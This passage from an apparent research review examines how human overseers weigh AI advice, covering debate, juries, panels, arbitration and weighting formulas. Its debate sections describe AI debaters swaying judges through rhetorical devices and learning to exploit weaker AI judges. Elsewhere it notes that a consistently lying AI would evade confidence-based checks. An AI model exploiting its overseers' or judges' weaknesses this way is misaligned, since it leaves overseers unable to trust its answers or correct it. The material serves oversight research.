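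Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had earlier built a system that offered advice only when it was likely to help. People made better decisions with it than with constant advice, and responded to the advice more positively. To use this approach in oversight, a developer would have to predict when the overseer is likely to be wrong and the AI right.

### The AI's confidence and track record

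Displaying the AI's confidence could help people tell which of its answers to doubt, if it is wrong more often when its confidence is lower. Changing when the advice appears doesn't give them this information. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that a confidence display helped people adjust their trust from case to case but didn't by itself make their decisions more accurate.

People may also pay more attention to the AI's verdict than to its confidence score. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists could see the AI's confidence for every finding, but a flag appeared only at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the AI's output before answering marked 20% of findings as present when its confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. The small difference in confidence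 is unlikely to explain the larger increase, so the flag probably had a strong effect.

A track record describes how accurate an AI has been over many questions. In Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, learning the AI's accuracy barely changed how people used it. But Pescetelli and Yeung's participants came to trust accurate advisers more when they got feedback on their own answers. Still, a track record can't show which of the AI's answers are wrong, and it won't persuade overseers who believe they are just as accurate as the AI.

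Feedback on past disagreements would be harder to dismiss. Without knowing either accuracy, the 70% accurate overseer in the earlier examples could see from the record that the 95% accurate AI was right in about nine of every ten disagreements. Sorting the record by subject or by the AI's confidence could also show where the overseer is usually right. No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of feedback with AI advice. Someone would also have to establish the right answers before the feedback could be given.

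### Explanations and prompts to reconsider

An explanation could help people tell good advice from bad if it pointed to evidence they could check. In the trivia tournaments, teams gave up wrong answers more often when an explanation referred to specific clues. But experiments that assigned explanations at random have found that explanations do little to help people spot an AI's mistakes.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations reduced rejections of correct advice from 30% to 25%. Explanations did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong advice (60% without them, 62% with them). Showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications also cut rejections of correct advice from 30% to 25%, but it raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58% to 64%. People who saw both did best, with 66.9% of their decisions correct, but they would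 have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation.

These explanations referred to photographs and specifications that participants could see, but each was an argument for the AI's conclusion. Participants may also have known too little about car prices to judge the argument. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently.

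Other explanations show only what influenced the AI. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) tested highlights on the words that had most affected an AI's verdict on short news items, which can't show whether a story is true. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of people's final answers matched its verdict, with or without the highlights. A version that revealed the highlights one at a time and warned about the AI's limits lowered this share, but may also have made people less willing to follow correct advice. The statistical evidence for these differences was weak.

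*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, varied whether an AI's suggestion came with highlighted text, written reasoning or neither. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who had no AI. When shown only the suggestion, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and online workers on about 76%.

Some interfaces prompt people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for it or ask for it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such interfaces reduced over-reliance, but *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) lists them among methods that can increase under-reliance. Guided reflection may do better. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

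Prompts like these mainly encourage doubt about the AI, but an overseer defending a wrong answer needs a reason to doubt that answer. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial usually listed where it and the doctor disagreed and criticised both assessments, which gave doctors such reasons. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to an ordinary chatbot hadn't significantly improved doctors' scores. But doctors in the later trial had more experience with chatbots, and the researchers didn't test the criticism separately from the rest of the AI's advice, so the effect of the criticism remains uncertain.

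Disagreement can make people reconsider. An emergency physician in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found it useful when an AI's recommendation differed from their own thinking, even if the AI was wrong, because it made them stop and consider why. One doctor's comment doesn't show how often this happens or whether it improves decisions.

### Second opinions

Lu and colleagues tested whether another person's opinion helps people judge an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw another worker's verdict on each review. These verdicts came from three groups of workers, who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews.

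Second opinions from the workers who agreed most with the AI reduced over-reliance by about 12 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 6. In every 100 reviews, these changes would prevent about three mistakes when the AI was wrong and add four or five when it was right. The overall change in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time, which is roughly the same threshold as for answering first in the veterinary experiment.

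When the other worker disagreed with the AI, participants followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Much of the harm may have come from inaccurate second opinions. The published agreement rates imply that the three groups of workers who gave them were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, all below the AI's 75%. A more accurate worker would disagree with correct AI advice less often.

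In a second experiment with 516 people, some participants read that the second opinions came from another AI. Whether people believed the opinions came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. Across all participants, having this option still increased under-reliance and didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. But about two thirds of the people with the option never used it. The researchers therefore compared the 31 people who had asked for an opinion from the high-agreement workers at least once with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, and their under-reliance wasn't significantly higher.

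This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group who chose to ask for help. They also asked for it almost as often when the AI was right (47% of reviews) as when it was wrong (51%), so they had little sense of when they needed another opinion.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compared advice from one, three and five AIs in an experiment with 260 participants. Each made 50 predictions about whether people earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered first, then read each AI's answer and a short explanation, and could then revise their own. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants' first answers 64% of the time.

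People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% vs. 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% vs. 64%). The difference on the reoffending task wasn't significant. Five AIs weren't significantly better than one on any task.

Neither under-reliance nor over-reliance changed significantly with the size of the panel, so the gain from three AIs probably came from better advice, rather than from people getting better at telling good advice from bad. If AIs that are each right 70% of the time make independent mistakes, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But these AIs were all trained on data from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of adding more.

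Agreement within the panel affected people's errors much more. The table shows results for panels of three when the majority disagreed with a person's first answer.

| Task | Under-reliance, unanimous panel | Under-reliance, split panel | Over-reliance, unanimous panel | Over-reliance, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10% | 54% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 46% | 69% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 41% | 63% | 68% | 35% |

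A single dissenting AI made people more likely to keep both right and wrong answers. Giving a unanimous panel more weight is reasonable if the AIs make mistakes independently, because a unanimous verdict from three of these AIs would then be right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a two-to-one verdict. But if the AIs share a mistake, their agreement will make an overseer more likely to accept it.

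With five AIs, people also became more accurate after seeing a four-to-one split, but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even splits confused them. A larger panel gives people more chances to see such splits, which may partly explain why five AIs didn't help more than three.

### Measured effects on both kinds of error

The studies used different tasks and definitions, so the directions in this table are easier to compare than the sizes.

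| Procedure | Study | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI | Fogliato and colleagues | Slightly higher (mistakes when the AI was right: 4% to 6%) | Slightly lower (mistakes when the AI was wrong: 38% to 34%) |
| See the advice before answering | Joaquin | Lower (average error: 18.6 to 12.7 points) | Not measurable, because the AI was always right |
| Feedback on past disagreements | None found | Unknown | Unknown |
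| Add an explanation | Mishra and colleagues | Lower (30% to 25%) | No clear change (60% to 62%) |
| Show separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | Mishra and colleagues | Lower (30% to 25%) | Higher (58% to 64%) |
| Reveal highlights gradually, with a warning about the AI's limits | Yao | Possibly higher | Possibly lower |
| Always show a second opinion from a high-agreement worker | Lu and colleagues | Higher (by about 6 points) | Lower (by about 12 points) |
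| Offer a second opinion on request, all participants | Lu and colleagues | Higher | No significant change |
| Offer a second opinion on request, 31 people who asked high-agreement workers | Lu and colleagues | No significant change | Lower (61% to 47%) |
| Use three AIs instead of one | Tsuchiya and Baba | No significant change | No significant change |
| Unanimous instead of split panel of three, income task | Tsuchiya and Baba | Lower (54% to 10%) | Higher (40% to 79%) |

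## Does hearing two AIs argue help overseers correct themselves?

An overseer who gets advice from one AI has to weigh its answer against their own. In debate, a procedure that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the overseer judges between two AIs instead. It usually works like this:

1. Two AIs get the same question, and each has to defend a different answer.
2. Both make an opening argument.
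3. Over a few more rounds, each responds to the other. In some versions the overseer can ask questions.
4. The overseer picks the answer they think is right.

A developer who uses debate for training rewards the AI that wins. Developers hope that honest arguments will tend to win, because a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

Debate might counter several suspected causes of discounting. Overseers hear the best case against their view, so they can compare their reasons with opposing reasons instead of a bare conclusion. One AI always agrees with them and the other always disagrees, so they have less reason to treat disagreement as a fault in the AI. They may also find it easier to side with one AI against another than to accept a machine's correction.

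But debate also gives every overseer an AI that supports their first answer, even when that answer is wrong. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments and Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers, people were more likely to keep a wrong answer if one of the AIs backed it.

### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. The judges then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy that argued for one answer (consultancy). The consultant's answer was assigned at random, so it was right about half the time.

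The table covers 448 sessions of each kind. Its last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before and after | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% to 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% to 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% to 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
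| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% to 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about 7 percentage points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges more accurate. The sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose general outlook causes them to make serious errors.

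Across both groups, judges corrected wrong answers about as often after a debate (45%) as after a consultancy (46%). Debate did better only because judges abandoned fewer right answers, 15% after a debate against 31% after a consultancy.

The second AI's support probably explains much of this. When a lone consultant contradicted them, judges switched to its answer 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. In a debate, where another AI defended their first answer, they switched 45% and 15% of the time. Judges in debates kept their first answers more often, as the panel results would predict, but they were also better at telling which ones to give up. They were three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, compared with one and a half times with a lone consultant.

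Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

Making the consultant wrong half the time is a harsh test of consultancy, because a real AI would normally argue for the answer it favours. If judges kept responding at the rates above, they would be as accurate with a consultant as with debate (70%) once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%. Debate's advantage in this experiment therefore applies mainly to AIs that an overseer has little reason to trust.

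### A larger experiment with a low starting point

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific topics that few people know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it gave up on them that decade after research suggested they weren't viable. Anyone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second statement, which is false.

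After rating their confidence, 92 people read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, then answered the specific question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

| Procedure | General belief | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
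|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

People with a wrong general belief gained the most from debate, but they still did worse than they would have by guessing. They also had more mistakes to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group, 13 of 36 for people with a wrong belief and 6 of 18 for people with a correct one. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

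The debate group's low starting accuracy probably makes its overall gain look larger than it is. The group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who answered at random the second time would have improved. If the debate group had changed their answers at the same rates as the consultancy group, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 47%, or about 6 of the 16 points they gained.

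Two more groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Their accuracy started at 52.0% and 50.5% and rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points after they read the debate, but neither gain was significant. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the opposite, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Debate does seem to have helped, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

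These larger numbers show the same pattern as the COVID-19 study, in which debate did better than consultancy because people kept more of their right answers. People abandoned 16% of their right answers after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. They corrected 35% of their wrong answers after a debate and 41% after a consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. After reading a debate on one question, 89 people answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate, but their accuracy on the second question wasn't reliably better than guessing.

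### Arguments that win for the wrong reasons

If overseers judge a debate partly by how the AIs argue, an AI can win without being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people and four detective stories. Judges read a debate in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then decided who was guilty without reading the story, and earned a bonus if they were right.

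In most of the debates, one side, sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes the other, used a rhetorical device. That side repeated an early framing of the case ("anchoring"), used logical fallacies, added technical jargon or argued at greater length. The devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even debate, the side using a device would win about 59% of the time.

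The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant on its own. The overall figure may be higher than it would be for typical uses of these devices, because the researchers tried each altered debate on six AI judges and rewrote it until at least one moved towards the side with the device and none moved away.

An honest AI could use the same devices, so the shift doesn't favour lies over truth. The effects might cancel out if both sides used them equally well. But a verdict that depends on style is less reliable, and a developer who rewarded the winners would also reward style. Liu and colleagues told their AIs to use the devices, so the experiment doesn't show that AIs would learn to do so. AIs did learn something similar in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues cite. Training debaters against a weaker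 AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Noticing a device may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Asking overseers to check the evidence behind each argument might therefore help, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

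Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The side that spoke first therefore won about 61% of the time, which is about the same advantage as arguing at greater length gave. But the speaking order within each story never changed, so the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

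### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so developers may want AIs to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues tested judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy barely changed for three other models from Google and OpenAI. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27% when it came second.

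To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a wrong general view. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if they were given strong enough reasons.

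Rahman and colleagues got more accurate judgments from GPT-4o by giving it personas based on their human participants' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs. When the debaters were also given these details, GPT-4o with personas judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

An AI judge can reach the wrong answer even when the honest debater argues correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic puzzles that an AI judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, which accounted for at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 comparisons. The weakest judge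 rejected right answers about as often as it endorsed wrong ones.

### Juries of human judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) distinguishes random mistakes by judges from systematic ones. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, because they favour each side equally often. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for longer arguments, always push in the same direction, so an AI can learn to exploit them. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, makes reducing systematic human error a priority.

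Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata have proposed using juries. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that a diverse jury may make this harder. As with panels of AI advisers, voting cancels out only the mistakes that members don't share. The table shows how often a majority would be right if jurors voted independently.

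| Chance that each juror is right | Jury of 3 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |

If most people fall for the same trick, a larger jury is more likely to fall for it, so adding jurors helps only when enough of them see through it.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate. The majority's answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the post-debate figure was the highest accuracy of any procedure in the human experiments. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, answers given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers.

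Most of the improvement came from the debate, since voting added only a few points to the individual results. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers, partly from the same people as in the individual results, so the group results aren't separate evidence that debate works. The make-up of the groups mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members held the correct general belief, and 41.7% of the time in the others. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't pick jurors for correct beliefs, but could pick people who are likely to disagree with one another.

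After the debate, 127 people discussed the question in small online groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before, 62.2% after), while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people discussed it with two AIs that argued for opposite answers, and they didn't improve significantly either.

None of these experiments varied the diversity of human juries, but Carro and colleagues varied it in AI juries of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the jurors were different models with different personas, but not when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Among the copies, jurors in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed juries, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made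 the difference.

### Letting the AIs settle it first

A debater has to keep defending its answer even if its opponent has shown that the answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose letting the AIs change their minds. Two AIs that have reached different answers look for the "crux", the premise or step they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds. The judge reads the exchange and decides.

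Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 graduate-level questions that one AI had answered correctly and the other had not. The judges were two weaker AIs, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had to go on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both AIs, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| The AIs' attempt to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
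| For comparison: always taking the better AI's first answer | 64.6% |

The judges did better when the AIs collaborated than when they debated, but always trusting the better AI would have done better still. The judges contributed very little to the collaboration, so the result depended almost entirely on whether the AIs had settled on the right answer. The AIs agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in a separate count the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are honest, and they warn of an "agreement trap" where both AIs agree on a wrong answer. With a stronger judge, debate worked slightly better than collaboration.

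No people judged these exchanges, and human overseers might respond quite differently. Once the AIs agree, an overseer who disagrees is again weighing their own answer against a single AI position, which is when people discount advice. They also lose the main benefit of debate in the human experiments, because if the AIs agree on a wrong answer, neither will defend the right answer that an overseer started with. Overseers might do better if they could still see the strongest argument for the answer the AIs dropped.

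### Overseers with firm views

The best evidence on firm views comes from Rahman and colleagues, who grouped judges' first answers by confidence.

| Confidence in first answer (out of 100) | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers abandoned: debate | Right answers abandoned: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
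| Moderate (40 to 70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70 or more) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Judges who felt sure of a wrong answer kept it two thirds of the time, even after hearing an AI argue against it for three rounds. Consultancy corrected slightly more of these answers than debate did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Confident judges were still more accurate overall after debate (70.7%) than after consultancy (63.4%), because they gave up fewer right answers. Some of their resistance was also justified, since the published rates imply that their first answers were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 57% for other judges.

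Carro and colleagues found that less confident people gained about 4 points more from debate, but the difference wasn't significant. Few of the participants probably held firm views, since the researchers had chosen unfamiliar topics and people's average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100.

Much of the earlier support for debate comes from people who couldn't form a firm view. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, but the questions were about a text they weren't allowed to read. Most of their mistakes in debates came from poor arguments by the AI on the correct side, especially badly chosen quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges also made mistakes by ending debates too early, often after a single round, and suggests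 making them wait for at least one more round. People who are already sure of the answer might be especially likely to stop early, but the study didn't test this.

None of these experiments tested debate on professionals judging a question in their own field, or on people who had already researched the answer themselves. The studies that recorded first answers also didn't compare debate with an AI that argued only for the answer it favoured. Liu and colleagues didn't record judges' prior beliefs, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people with firm views are less swayed by rhetorical devices, or more easily swayed when the devices support their own side. To find out whether debate helps the overseers most likely to reject a correction, researchers could, for example, ask radiologists to record a diagnosis and then randomly assign them either an AI's own assessment or a debate about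 the scan.

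## Can a disagreement be settled without relying on the overseer's opinion?

In debate, the overseer gives the final verdict, and overseers who feel sure of a wrong answer often keep it. An organisation can avoid this by having a formula, another person or a direct check of the result settle disagreements with the AI, though the overseer's answer may still count.

### Combining answers by a fixed weight

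The simplest method is to have the overseer and the AI answer separately and combine their answers with a formula. To set the weights, the organisation needs past cases with known answers, on which neither side saw the other's estimate. In the earlier example, the overseer's errors were typically 10 units and the AI's 5, and the best weight on the AI was 0.80. That assumed unrelated errors. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best weight is

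(σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) ÷ (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

A correlation of 0.25 raises the weight in the example to about 0.88. The organisation should also correct for any habit of guessing too high or too low, and measure again whenever the AI changes.

When one overseer and one AI give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, fixed weights based on accuracy always favour the more accurate side. Several overseers can outvote the AI, however. If everyone errs independently, each vote should count in proportion to log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). That is 0.85 for an overseer who is right 70% of the time and 2.94 for an AI that is right 95% of the time, so four such overseers who all disagree with the AI should overrule it, but three shouldn't. If the organisation collects probabilities instead of verdicts, even a single overseer can change the result by being very sure.

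Some of the evidence for combining answers comes from medical diagnosis. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged doctors' independent diagnoses into a weighted list. Lists from just two doctors were more accurate than individual doctors, and accuracy rose with groups of up to nine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that groups combining people and AIs were the most accurate. Both studies used written cases, so doctors had little chance to notice anything the descriptions left out.

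A person adds less when the AI is much better than they are. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 90%, slightly higher than either group of doctors who worked with it, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

Fixed weights do worst when the overseer has important information that the AI lacks. Suppose that in one case in 20 the overseer has read a letter missing from the AI's file, so the overseer's error is typically 2 units and the AI's is 30. A formula that gives the AI a weight of 0.80 will be off by about 24 units in these cases, which raises the typical error across all cases from 4.5 to 6.9. An overseer who always gave the AI a weight of 0.30 would have a slightly higher typical error of 7.3. If the overseer could override the formula in just those cases, the typical error would fall to 4.4.

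Allowing overrides can help even if people often misuse them. In this example, overrides reduce the total squared error as long as more than about one in eight is based on real knowledge. If the AI's worst errors were smaller, that share would have to be larger.

Someone still has to decide whether to act on a combined probability. If a false alarm causes a loss of C and a miss causes a loss of M, the best policy is to act when the probability is above C ÷ (C + M). In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues mathematically that developers should usually train an AI to report accurate probabilities and let its users set this cut-off, because their losses from each kind of mistake may change. But when people find probabilities hard to use, building the cut-off into the system can work better. The argument is about the losses from mistakes, so it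 doesn't show that a formula should replace an overseer's private knowledge.

### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

An organisation can also prevent many disagreements by never asking both sides the same question. In a 2025 editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose this for radiology. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America.) They describe three arrangements:

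- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test this proposal in clinics. It has some support from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, including Rajpurkar. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, the best design gives a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

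*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, suggests a similar division for rating AI outputs. The report calls this hybridisation, a term that also covers combining both sides' ratings of every output.

Jain and colleagues tested dividing their fact-checking task between the AI and the workers according to the AI's confidence. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted that verdict. The remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences went to the workers.

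| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Workers' majority, all sentences | 80.6% |
| AI, all sentences | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, workers' majority otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, but workers also see the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Dividing the work produced a small but statistically significant gain in accuracy. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

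Workers who saw the AI's evidence without its verdict had no opposing answer to discount. In an experiment on the low-confidence sentences, showing only the evidence raised individual workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong.

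In a later round, practised workers were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made them more accurate. Showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. The division itself still helped, with accuracy reaching 90.3%, but an organisation that never retested the details could end up harming its overseers' work.

A larger problem is that nobody examines the confident verdicts. On the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. An AI that lied consistently would also look confident. The organisation could have people check a random sample of confident verdicts, which would show how common such mistakes were but leave most of them uncorrected.

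### Asking a third person

Breast-screening services often have two people read each mammogram. If the readers disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, one or more radiologists decide, a step called arbitration. Several studies have examined replacing the second reader with an AI.

*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that the AI recalled as many women as the second human reader but disagreed with the first reader more often. It missed some cancers that the human readers caught, but it also flagged some that neither reader had recalled. Patients would benefit from those additional detections only if arbitrators accepted the AI's recommendation to recall.

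*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined 93 cases in which arbitrators overruled an AI that had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Thirteen of the cancers were detected at that screening, 28 before the next one, and 52 at the next one. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbitrators good reason to doubt it, but in 24 it had marked only the cancer.

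These cases show that bringing in new people doesn't guarantee that a correct objection from an AI will succeed. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI. This doesn't show that arbitration did more harm than good, because arbitrators also dismiss false alarms.

A simulation can entirely miss overseers' tendency to discount AI advice. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* combined an AI's opinions on 275,900 mammograms with past human decisions. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, the study used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the second reader's opinion. Where there had been no arbitration, the two human readers had agreed, so the AI was automatically overruled. The simulation therefore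 couldn't show whether a real arbitrator would have followed the AI's advice.

### Hiding the source and scoring overrides

A stricter form of arbitration would hide which answer came from the AI. The adjudicator would see both answers in the same format and in random order, before forming a view of their own. No published experiment seems to have compared this with ordinary arbitration of disagreements between people and AIs. The AI's writing style might reveal which answer was its own unless someone rewrote both answers.

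Hiding the source of each answer prevents prejudice against the AI, but it also hides the AI's track record. If a blind adjudicator who is right 70% of the time settles disagreements between the overseer who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 95% of the time, and all three err independently, the final answers will be right 89% of the time. That is better than the 77.5% the overseer gets by switching to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, but worse than the 95% from accepting every answer the AI gives.

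After the blind judgment, the organisation could take the track record into account. The AI is right in 89% of these disagreements, so the adjudicator should overturn its answer only if they are more than 89% sure the overseer is right. If the adjudicator is only 70% sure, the AI still has a 78% chance of being right.

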